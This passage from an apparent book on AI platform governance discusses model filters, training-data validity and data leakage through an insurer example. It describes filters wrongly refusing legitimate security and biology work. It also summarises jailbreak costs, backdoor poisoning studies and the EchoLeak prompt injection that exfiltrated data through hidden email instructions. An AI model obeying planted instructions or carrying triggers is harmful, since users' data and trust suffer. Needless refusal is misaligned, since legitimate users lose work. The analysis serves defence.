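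Human reviewers can weigh context that a filter misses, but they can't read everything. At two minutes each, reviewing the single filter's 101,000 flags would take almost 3,400 hours. Owners have to reserve human review for the most serious cases, so reviewers see only what the automated layers send them.

Those layers can fail together. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged chats never reached a reviewer. Adding layers multiplies protection only if they fail independently. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and monitoring independently misses 20%, the two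 together should miss 1%, but they miss every attack if one setting disables both.

Anthropic later had a model search the 133 million exchanges for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Rare harm is hard to find even in hindsight, and many apparent attacks come from professional testers.

The last layer is repair. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale to decide which reports are urgent. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers something their existing tools don't, works for many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to discover. By this measure, a jailbreak that helped someone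 find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would not matter today, because every scanner detects it.

Fixes also need to be retested, ideally by whoever found the flaw. The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests in its test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

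### How much effort it takes to break the safeguards

That jailbreak took six hours to develop. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also describes how the institute's testers sent thousands of automated prompts to another, unnamed system until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

Strong safeguards take more work to break than they used to. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Davies, the first took about ten minutes and the second over seven hours. But the testers broke the first with an attack that was already public, so part of the difference reflects whether a known attack still worked. Davies calls attack time a rough measure. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

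Protection also varies with the subject. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Owners have concentrated on the worst harms, so someone who wants help forging a medical certificate probably faces weaker defences. Results for bioweapons filters may not apply to fraud against the insurer.

Expert hours may also matter less as attacks become automated. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders also automate their testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

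Money may be a better measure, since it covers both people and machines. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. A cost of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group. The wide range in cost also means that a developer who chooses a base model is choosing its safeguards, perhaps without knowing how they compare with those of other models.

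### The cost of strict settings

Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are designed to block clearly criminal work, such as writing ransomware. They also block penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own systems, because the filters can't detect whether the company has agreed. Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by blocking many requests that are probably harmless, such as some searches for vulnerabilities that other tools could find. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

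OpenAI made a similar choice. Its filters for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, though that doesn't mean they prevent ten times more attacks. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may block legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security.

A low average rate of wrongful refusals can hide a much higher rate in a few professions. If an owner wrongly refuses 0.05% of 100 million requests, it refuses 50,000. If biologists make 500,000 of the requests and receive nearly all the refusals, they lose about one request in ten, while other users are almost unaffected. Medical researchers have the most to lose because models have become good at their work. UK AISI found that models can be up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude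 Fable 5.1, the version for general use blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

The same skills make misuse dangerous. In another UK AISI study, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, but a single success could kill a great many people. Some users seem to be trying. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development.

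In the single-filter example, the owner wrongly blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is justified if the harmful request might lead to a pandemic, but not if it would only produce an offensive poem. Security requests fall between these cases. Strict filters stop defenders from using the model, while attackers can switch to a less protected one that may be nearly as good. The case for blocking is therefore strongest where a model can do something that no other available model can, and Anthropic tries to use this criterion for finding vulnerabilities.

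An owner can also make a wrongful refusal less disruptive. When a filter stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that under 5% of uses end this way. A programmer may lose little by this, but an insurer could have a model it has never tested answering its customers. If no filter setting is good enough, the owner can withhold the model. In November 2026, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* quoted chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused general release of new leading models until its misuse filters improved.

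### Who should choose the settings

App developers have a good claim to choose the filter settings for ordinary harms, because they know what their users need. A claims assistant has to read accounts of assaults and overdoses, which a general filter for violence or drugs might block. A homework app for children may need stricter rules than the platform owner's. The owner can't work out the right setting for each of thousands of apps.

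The platform owner should control the filters for the most severe harms. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who don't use the app, so its developer gains little from strict filters and has to deal with complaints about them. If developers could switch the filters off, an attacker would only need to find one developer who had done so, or sign up as a developer. It is safer to loosen the rules only for professionals who have been vetted.

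OpenAI already divides control this way in deciding when a model using a computer should stop and ask the user to confirm an action. The model follows OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that the developer can set. The same arrangement for jailbreaks would let the insurer tighten any filter and relax those for ordinary harms, but not weaken the filters for weapons or serious hacking below the owner's minimum.

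The owner's choices also need some scrutiny, because preventing harm is not its only interest. Bansal reports that Fable 5's filters also catch attempts at distillation, or training another model on its answers. That may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors. Publishing the blocked categories, as Anthropic has done for cybersecurity, lets developers judge whether a rule serves the public or the company. Developers also need to know when a filter has acted. If the insurer's assistant suddenly stops answering questions about overdoses abroad, the insurer needs to be able to tell a blocked request from a fault in its own server.

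## Training-data validity: what an owner can know and disclose

An owner can change a filter in an afternoon, but a fault in the training data becomes part of the model's weights, and removing it takes further training or a new model. Such faults are also hard to find, because nobody has read more than a tiny part of the data. The owner does at least have the data, which the insurer never sees.

### Five ways that data can be invalid

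Some training data is inaccurate. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies influence operations, reports a test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a 2023 article in which the Russian outlet RT spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word.

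Accurate data also goes out of date. That model's training text ends in December 2023, so it can't include a government's 2024 change to a compensation limit.

A dataset can be unrepresentative even if every document in it is accurate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched an open training dataset for text that matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained a Llama model further on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese favoured the government more than the original model's did. Commercial models also tend to describe China's institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. State media in their training data could explain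 this, but outsiders can't inspect that data to confirm it.

Courts may not settle whether an owner obtained its data lawfully until long after the model is on sale. A federal judge in California held that it was fair for Meta to train its AI on the work of 13 bestselling authors without their consent. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the authors want to appeal and argue that courts have already disagreed on the question. Even if they win, Meta will already have trained the model on their books.

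Finally, someone may have tampered with the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on text with 250 planted documents produced gibberish whenever their input contained a certain phrase.

Fixing one fault in training data can make another worse. If an owner removes all state-coordinated articles from its Chinese data, it may have little text left on some subjects. If the insurer avoids outdated replies by fine-tuning only on this year's, it may have no examples of rare events such as a volcanic ash cloud.

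### Who controls which data

The owner chooses the pretraining data, but the insurer's assistant also depends on data that the owner doesn't choose.

| Data | Who chooses it | Example of a fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Owner | Old compensation limits | Further training or a new model |
| Fine-tuning examples | Insurer | Past replies that apply superseded terms | Remove them and fine-tune again |
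| Policy documents for retrieval | Insurer | Last year's policy | Replace the file |
| Web pages that the chatbot searches | Owner decides which sites to allow; strangers write the pages | A planted page about entry rules | Block the site |

The insurer can check its own data by reading it. Reading 3,000 past replies at two minutes each would take 100 hours, a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid training the model on its staff's old mistakes. The insurer should also check that it may lawfully use customers' correspondence to train the model.

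### Why nobody reads the pretraining data

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many owners use, adds roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release. At one minute per item, checking one release would take almost 17,000 people a year of full-time work. Random checks are also unlikely to catch rare faults. If 250 of the 2 billion items were poisoned, a team that read 100,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on responsible generative AI, calls manual curation infeasible at this scale.

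Owners therefore work on the data in bulk. They select sources, such as particular crawls, licensed archives and code collections, then extract the text from the web pages and filter it automatically.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets through the published filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They copied real pages from Common Crawl, replaced readers' comments in the copies with planted ones, and ran the copies through the filters. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters.

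share of all pages that end up in the data with a planted comment = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The filters removed most of the affected pages, but they also removed most pages with genuine comments, letting only 7.2% of those through. They check features such as length, language and writing quality rather than accuracy, so false text can pass if it is well written. The 0.13% figure is roughly an upper limit, because it assumes that an attacker reaches every page with comments. It is still about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

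Deduplication removes repeated documents, which a model is more likely to memorise. Common Crawl archived the RT article at least 17 times in 2023, which DFRLab thinks is probably why Llama could reproduce it. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, deduplication made no difference, presumably because each planted comment was on a different page.

Provenance records show where and when the owner collected each document, on what terms, and which filters it passed. They don't make a document true, but they let the owner find everything that came from a source it later stops trusting and work out which models were trained on that material. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose extending such records into a chain that runs from source data through retrieval to the system's final action. An insurer with such a chain could trace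 its system's wrong answer about a missed connection back to last year's policy file.

Documentation describes a dataset as a whole. In a datasheet, for example, the owner answers standard questions about who assembled the data, what it contains and which uses it doesn't suit. Datasheets help only if owners fill them in consistently. Raza and colleagues found that inconsistent documentation makes it hard to compare successive releases of a model.

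Owners also test the finished model, which can reveal a fault whatever its source, but testers find only the faults they look for. According to Raza and colleagues, existing benchmarks cover bias and toxic language extensively but give little coverage to provenance.

### How few documents it takes to poison a model

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. This would protect large models, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues, mainly from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally learned from proportionally more clean text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training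 data, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. At every model size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents amounted to only 0.00016% of it.

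The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to teach this behavior. If someone has tampered with the insurer's fine-tuning examples, adding more good ones probably won't solve the problem.

The study's model with 13 billion parameters is small next to Llama's 405 billion, and gibberish would annoy the insurer's customers without misleading them. Some accounts therefore make too much of the study. DFRLab, for example, cites it as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large and highly capable models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining poison survives realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents. When they kept training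 some poisoned models on clean text, the attack slowly weakened. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas Anthropic points out that real attackers struggle mainly to get them there.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poison planted only in pretraining data survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary capability tests showed no sign of it.

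Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. That is true if the defender knows roughly what to look for, but an owner that has never seen the trigger phrase is unlikely to type it during testing.

### Planted pages and recycled mistakes

Propagandists want models to repeat false stories to everyone, so they don't need hidden triggers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that the articles are meant for machines.

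DFRLab counted 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It concludes that propagandists have already compromised training data, but the evidence for Pravda is weaker than that. Most of the pages are too new for the Llama model that DFRLab tested, and owners filter crawls before using them. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation during 2023, and DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of that material. (This doesn't prove that Llama never learned from it, since models can't recite most of what they read.)

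Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text could change a model's preferences. They trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to favour that company too. Post-training then removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, the poison worked better in larger models, so owners can't assume that size protects a model.

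A false page can reach users much sooner through retrieval. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, while 8% cited a Pravda site. The study criticises NewsGuard for choosing obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

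They also offer a different explanation, "data voids", which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations came in answer to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories. The test was small and took place on a single day, but the explanation is plausible. It doesn't excuse the owner, though, because propagandists and fraudsters can create a void by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Criminals could also use existing gaps. For example, few reliable pages explain how one insurer handles strikes at one airport, so a criminal could publish pages on the subject that give a fake hotline for claims.

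An owner can block a site from its chatbot's searches as soon as it learns of a problem with the site, but some owners are slow to do even this. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported in July 2026 that mainstream chatbots were still citing an EU-sanctioned outlet, although the EU publishes the names of those it sanctions. Blocking a site also misses copies of its content elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors who used Pravda sites as sources, and few owners would block Wikipedia.

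Models' own mistakes can spread the same way unintentionally. Suppose a chatbot invents a court ruling that travel insurers must pay for missed connections, and a blogger copies it. Other writers cite the blog, a crawler collects their pages, and a later model is trained on several apparently independent sources for the ruling. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat it within days. Raza and colleagues warn that output from older models can contaminate the training data of newer ones, and that repeated contamination can degrade the newer models, an effect called model collapse. The newest models rarely invent references, but older models' inventions may remain online. Owners can catch some of these by checking citations against court databases and library catalogues, which is much easier than checking whether an argument is sound.

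### What the law makes owners publish

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and suppliers of older ones have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, suppliers name large public datasets, describe other kinds of data, and list the 10% of web domains that supplied the most text (small companies can list fewer). They don't have to list individual pages or works.

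California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Developers must disclose where the data came from, when they collected it, whether they are still collecting it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). The law also counts a company as a developer if it substantially modifies a system, which can include fine-tuning. An insurer that fine-tunes a model for Californian customers may therefore have to publish its own summary.

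xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and violates several constitutional rights, including free speech. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

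### Whether a summary helps the insurer

An insurer that is choosing a base model could read the summaries with a few practical questions in mind.

| The insurer's question | What a summary can tell it | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know this year's compensation limits? | When the owner stopped collecting data | Whether the model learned the limits correctly |
| Does it know the rules in every country where we sell? | The main languages and largest web domains (EU) | How much of the text concerns each country's insurance rules |
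| Has anyone planted false pages? | Whether a large propaganda site is on the list (EU) | Whether smaller sites or single pages got in |
| Could the owner lose a copyright case over the data? | Whether the data includes copyrighted works (California) | Whether the owner used them lawfully |

The collection dates are the most useful item. If collection stopped in 2025, the insurer knows it must supply the 2026 rules through retrieval. The EU's list of domains could reveal a site with 40,000 pages of propaganda, but not 250 documents scattered across ordinary sites. Creators face a similar limit. In Popular AI's example, an illustrator might learn which dataset to check but not whether it contains a particular drawing.

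Even a complete list of documents wouldn't show how the model behaves, because its behavior also depends on how the owner weighted the sources and on post-training. A summary can give the insurer reason to reject or supplement a model, but rarely enough reason to trust it with a claim.

### Trade secrets and security

Owners object that fuller disclosure would help their competitors. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The objection is fair for an owner's filters and the proportions of its sources, which may have taken years of experiments to get right. It is much less convincing for the facts in the insurer's table, since a competitor gains little from a cut-off date or a list of languages. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a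 campaign page that supports California, objects that xAI is claiming other people's data as its own secret, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. An attacker who knew exactly which pages an owner collects, and when, would know where to plant text. If the owner also published its filters, the attacker could test the text against them first, as Graf and colleagues assume attackers would. But naming Common Crawl as a source reveals very little, because people in the field already know that owners use it.

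An owner could publish the training data's dates, languages and main sources, and show page lists and filter settings only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. It could also answer specific questions from developers. The insurer, for example, would like to know whether the data includes its national regulator's website and when the owner last collected it, but doesn't need the whole list of pages. An owner with good provenance records could look that up in minutes. If the owner can't answer, the insurer should assume that the model hasn't learned the regulator's current rules, and should supply them through retrieval.

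## Leakage: the routes by which sensitive information escapes

Retrieval can give the insurer's assistant facts that the model never learned, but it also gives the model access to customers' private records. Darapaneni and colleagues describe four routes by which personal data leaks from a generative AI system: the training corpus, retrieved documents, stored memory and logs. The same detail can leak by several routes, because a system often makes another copy of a record each time it handles it.

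### One customer's claim file

Suppose the customer who missed her connection in Madrid also fell ill there. Her claim file contains her phone number, her bank details and a letter the hospital emailed to the insurer. She asks the chatbot when the insurer will pay.

| What happens | Where a copy may stay | How it could reach the wrong person | Who can prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types her claim number and mentions her illness | Chat history | She shares a link to the chat, and a search engine lists it | Owner |
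| The chatbot sends an extract to the insurer | Insurer's log | The extract includes health details that the question didn't require, and staff read them | Owner can shorten the extract; insurer can keep less |
| The insurer's server searches the claim files | Search index | The search returns her file to another customer | Insurer |
| The server sends passages from her file to the hosted model | Owner's API log | An instruction hidden in an email on file makes the model send her details to an attacker | Both |
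| The server saves the answer for reuse | Cache | A customer with a similar question gets her answer | Insurer |
| The chatbot remembers that she has a claim | Long-term memory | A relative who uses her account sees it | Owner |
| The insurer fine-tunes a model on old claims | Model's weights | The model gives a stranger her phone number | Insurer can remove the number; owner can offer private training |
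| The owner goes bankrupt | Buyer's machines | The buyer uses her chats in ways she never agreed to | Owner and the court |

She can see and delete only the chat history and perhaps the chatbot's memory. She may not know that the other copies exist.

### The training corpus

A model memorises training text when it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the training text more probable. General patterns help the model predict most sentences, but no pattern predicts the digits of a phone number, so the model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. Each time the number is repeated in the training data, the model memorises it more strongly. A fact that appears many times can therefore leak, while the model mostly guesses wrongly about a fact that appears only once, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof.

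Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured how repetition affects leakage using email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed company's emails that was in the tested models' training data. They recovered about one in 600 of the addresses that appeared once and one in four of those that appeared at least 50 times.

Models also reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make them. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three open models with their full pretraining data. When the researchers gave the models ordinary sentences, 0.4% to 2.8% of outputs contained a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). When they targeted training text, the share rose to 9.0% to 13.6%. With no prompt, one model reached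 41.4%, but most of what it reproduced was computer code and coding exercises. None of the three had gone through post-training, so the rates may be quite different for a finished chatbot.

Finished chatbots memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers report extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. The amount memorised depends heavily on the book and the model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books, while most models had memorised little of some other books.

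In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in GEMA v. OpenAI that the weights of ChatGPT's model contained the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and that this was copying under German law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who requested it. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal. The case concerned copyright, not privacy, but the court's reasoning about where the text is stored would apply equally to a memorised phone number. Famous lyrics are much easier for a model to memorise than a claim file, however, because they are on many websites.

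Fine-tuning is the greater danger for the insurer's customers, because the examples come from their own correspondence. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each value between 1 and 50 times. At ten repetitions, they could recover at least half of the values from two of the models. A customer whose email signature includes her phone number could easily repeat it ten times during one long dispute. Deduplication wouldn't help much, since each of her emails is different.

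### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of models that the training might produce:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

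If δ is zero, adding or removing one customer's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε (e is about 2.718), so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain customer's record was in the training data, and then studies the finished model.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance the attacker could reasonably arrive at |
|---|---|---|
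| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |

The δ term allows for a small probability that this limit fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published a few records at random could satisfy the definition.

The usual method, called DP-SGD, limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise to every update. The noise hides what the model learned from one customer, but it also hides patterns that only a few customers share. A claims model trained this way might handle lost luggage well but do badly on rare claims, such as those after a volcanic ash cloud. More noise gives a smaller ε and a less accurate model. Training on more records reduces the loss of accuracy, because the same noise then has less effect.

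Noor and colleagues found no leaks when they trained models using DP-SGD with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, even at 50 repetitions, though the models lost accuracy to varying degrees. Limiting each example's effect without adding noise only delayed the leaks. These results are stronger than the formal guarantee, which covers only one training example. For a customer who appears in ten examples, ε rises to 50, which guarantees almost nothing. A trainer who wants a meaningful guarantee for each customer has to treat all of that customer's examples as one record and add more noise.

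Only the platform owner can apply differential privacy to a hosted model, because the fine-tuning runs on its machines. The insurer can more simply replace names and numbers with placeholders before uploading its examples. The assistant doesn't need to learn anyone's phone number, since it can look one up. Darapaneni and colleagues advise against fine-tuning on personal data by default because the data can't be erased from the weights on request, and methods for making a model "unlearn" it are still at the research stage.

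### Retrieved documents

Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant at an Indian insurer. A claims officer is allowed to see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Unless someone configures the search software to enforce this restriction, it may return whichever file best matches her question, even if that is claim 4472.

The insurer has to check permissions before a document reaches the model. If it instead gives the model every matching file and an instruction to reveal only what the user may see, a jailbreak can override that instruction, and even a model that follows it might let a file the user may not see influence its answer. Output filters are unlikely to detect this, because an answer about someone else's claim looks like any other answer about a claim.

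The insurer can run this check in several ways. It can label each passage with the people who may see it and have the search skip the rest, although it must update many labels whenever the rules change. It can keep separate stores for separate groups, which isolates them best but duplicates documents. Or it can search everything and discard forbidden passages before they reach the model. Darapaneni and colleagues consider this last method insufficient alone, because the store has already released the passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. For customers, the insurer's server could search only the files of the logged-in customer. It should identify her by her login, never by a claim number she types.

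The search index needs the same protection as the files. Many systems search by converting each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Researchers have reconstructed most of the original text from these numbers, even though the numbers look anonymous.

### How prompt injection becomes a leak

Permission checks don't stop prompt injection, because the user is entitled to see the private data. An app is at risk when it combines access to such data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send information out. A stranger can then use that text to instruct the model to find the data and send it out.

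Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files, had a flaw that could let outsiders obtain confidential information. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could put confidential information into a web address, which the employee's software would open automatically, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it and said no customers had been affected.

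An app is much safer if it lacks any one of the three ingredients. The insurer's assistant needs the claim files, which include emails from hotels and hospitals, so the easiest ingredient to remove is the route for sending data out. The owner can stop its chatbot from loading images or links from unapproved addresses. The insurer can restrict where its server sends data and require staff to approve any letter or payment.

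Another defence uses two models. The first reads the strangers' text without access to tools or other data, then passes a structured summary to the second, which has that access. Hidden instructions can then take over only the first model. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that this protection fails if an attacker can pass instructions through the summary. The insurer could reduce that risk by limiting the summary to fixed fields, such as a date and an amount.

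### Stored memory

A chatbot may store earlier conversations, facts about the user, and answers that it can reuse to save money. This data leaks when the system mistakes one user's data for another's. In March 2023, a bug in software that OpenAI used for temporary storage let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details, such as billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and notified those subscribers. Safety training would not have prevented the leak, because the bug was outside the model.

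A cache of reusable answers can cause the same kind of leak without any bug. If it matches questions by meaning, it treats "When will you pay my claim?" as the same question from every customer and may give one customer another's answer. The system must keep each customer's answers separate or not save any that contain personal data. Darapaneni and colleagues choose the second rule for their Indian insurer, whose retention policy includes these limits.

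| What the system keeps | For how long | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | 30 days | The same person's earlier messages |
| Long-term memory | 180 days, renewed by use | Explicit facts that the person can see, but no guesses about her |
| Cache of reusable answers | 7 days, or until a source document changes | No personal data |
| Owner's temporary copy of a prompt | Minutes | The current request |
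| Fine-tuned weights | Life of the model | No personal data by default |

The periods are the book's own choices and are not based on tests. The ban on guesses is useful because a model might infer an illness from a customer's questions, and she could hardly correct a record she doesn't know about.

The insurer can apply most of these limits on its own server, but it can't inspect the owner's temporary copies and has to rely on its contract for those. In the chatbot, only the owner can set the limits and separate one customer's memory from another's. If a customer asks the insurer to erase her file, the insurer also has to find the passages, embeddings, saved answers and summaries made from it, which it can do quickly only if it recorded where each one came from.

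### Logs

Logs contain whatever people type, including information they should not share. In April 2023, engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into a public chatbot to have it checked. Samsung lost control of a copy of the code without any break-in, and then banned the chatbot.

Users have also published their chats by accident. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made a chat discoverable, but many apparently hadn't understood what that meant, and OpenAI removed the option. Weeks later, Forbes reported that more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok were also open to search engines. Grok's share button had created a public page for each one without a clear warning. Only the platform owner can fix this, by keeping shared pages out of search engines by default, making the links expire, and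 warning people when a chat appears to contain medical or financial details.

Third-party developers keep logs too. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied custom versions of ChatGPT made by outside developers. Of the 1,568 that connected to external services, 738 collected users' queries, so conversations with one company's chatbot also reached another company. Many of these apps presumably needed the query to answer it, so collecting it wasn't necessarily misuse. OpenAI told users that it did not independently verify those services' privacy practices. It now limits the data that listed plugins may collect, but it can't see what happens to that data on a developer's server.

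A court can also override an owner's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. Removing names may not protect someone who described an unusual illness on a particular trip.

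The preservation order did not cover API customers with agreements under which OpenAI stored none of their data. An insurer with such an agreement was therefore better protected than one relying on OpenAI's usual practice of deleting logs after 30 days.

But owners and insurers have reasons to keep logs. An owner needs them to find jailbreaks spread over many conversations, and the insurer needs them to work out why its assistant told a customer that her claim would succeed. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest recording which passage the model received but not copying its text, which the insurer already has on file. The system would keep the full answer only in cases such as when a claims officer relies on it or a reviewer blocks it. This works well for disputes about claims but less well for detecting misuse, because an investigator needs the attacker's words. The owner might therefore keep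 flagged conversations for longer and delete the rest.

### When the platform owner fails

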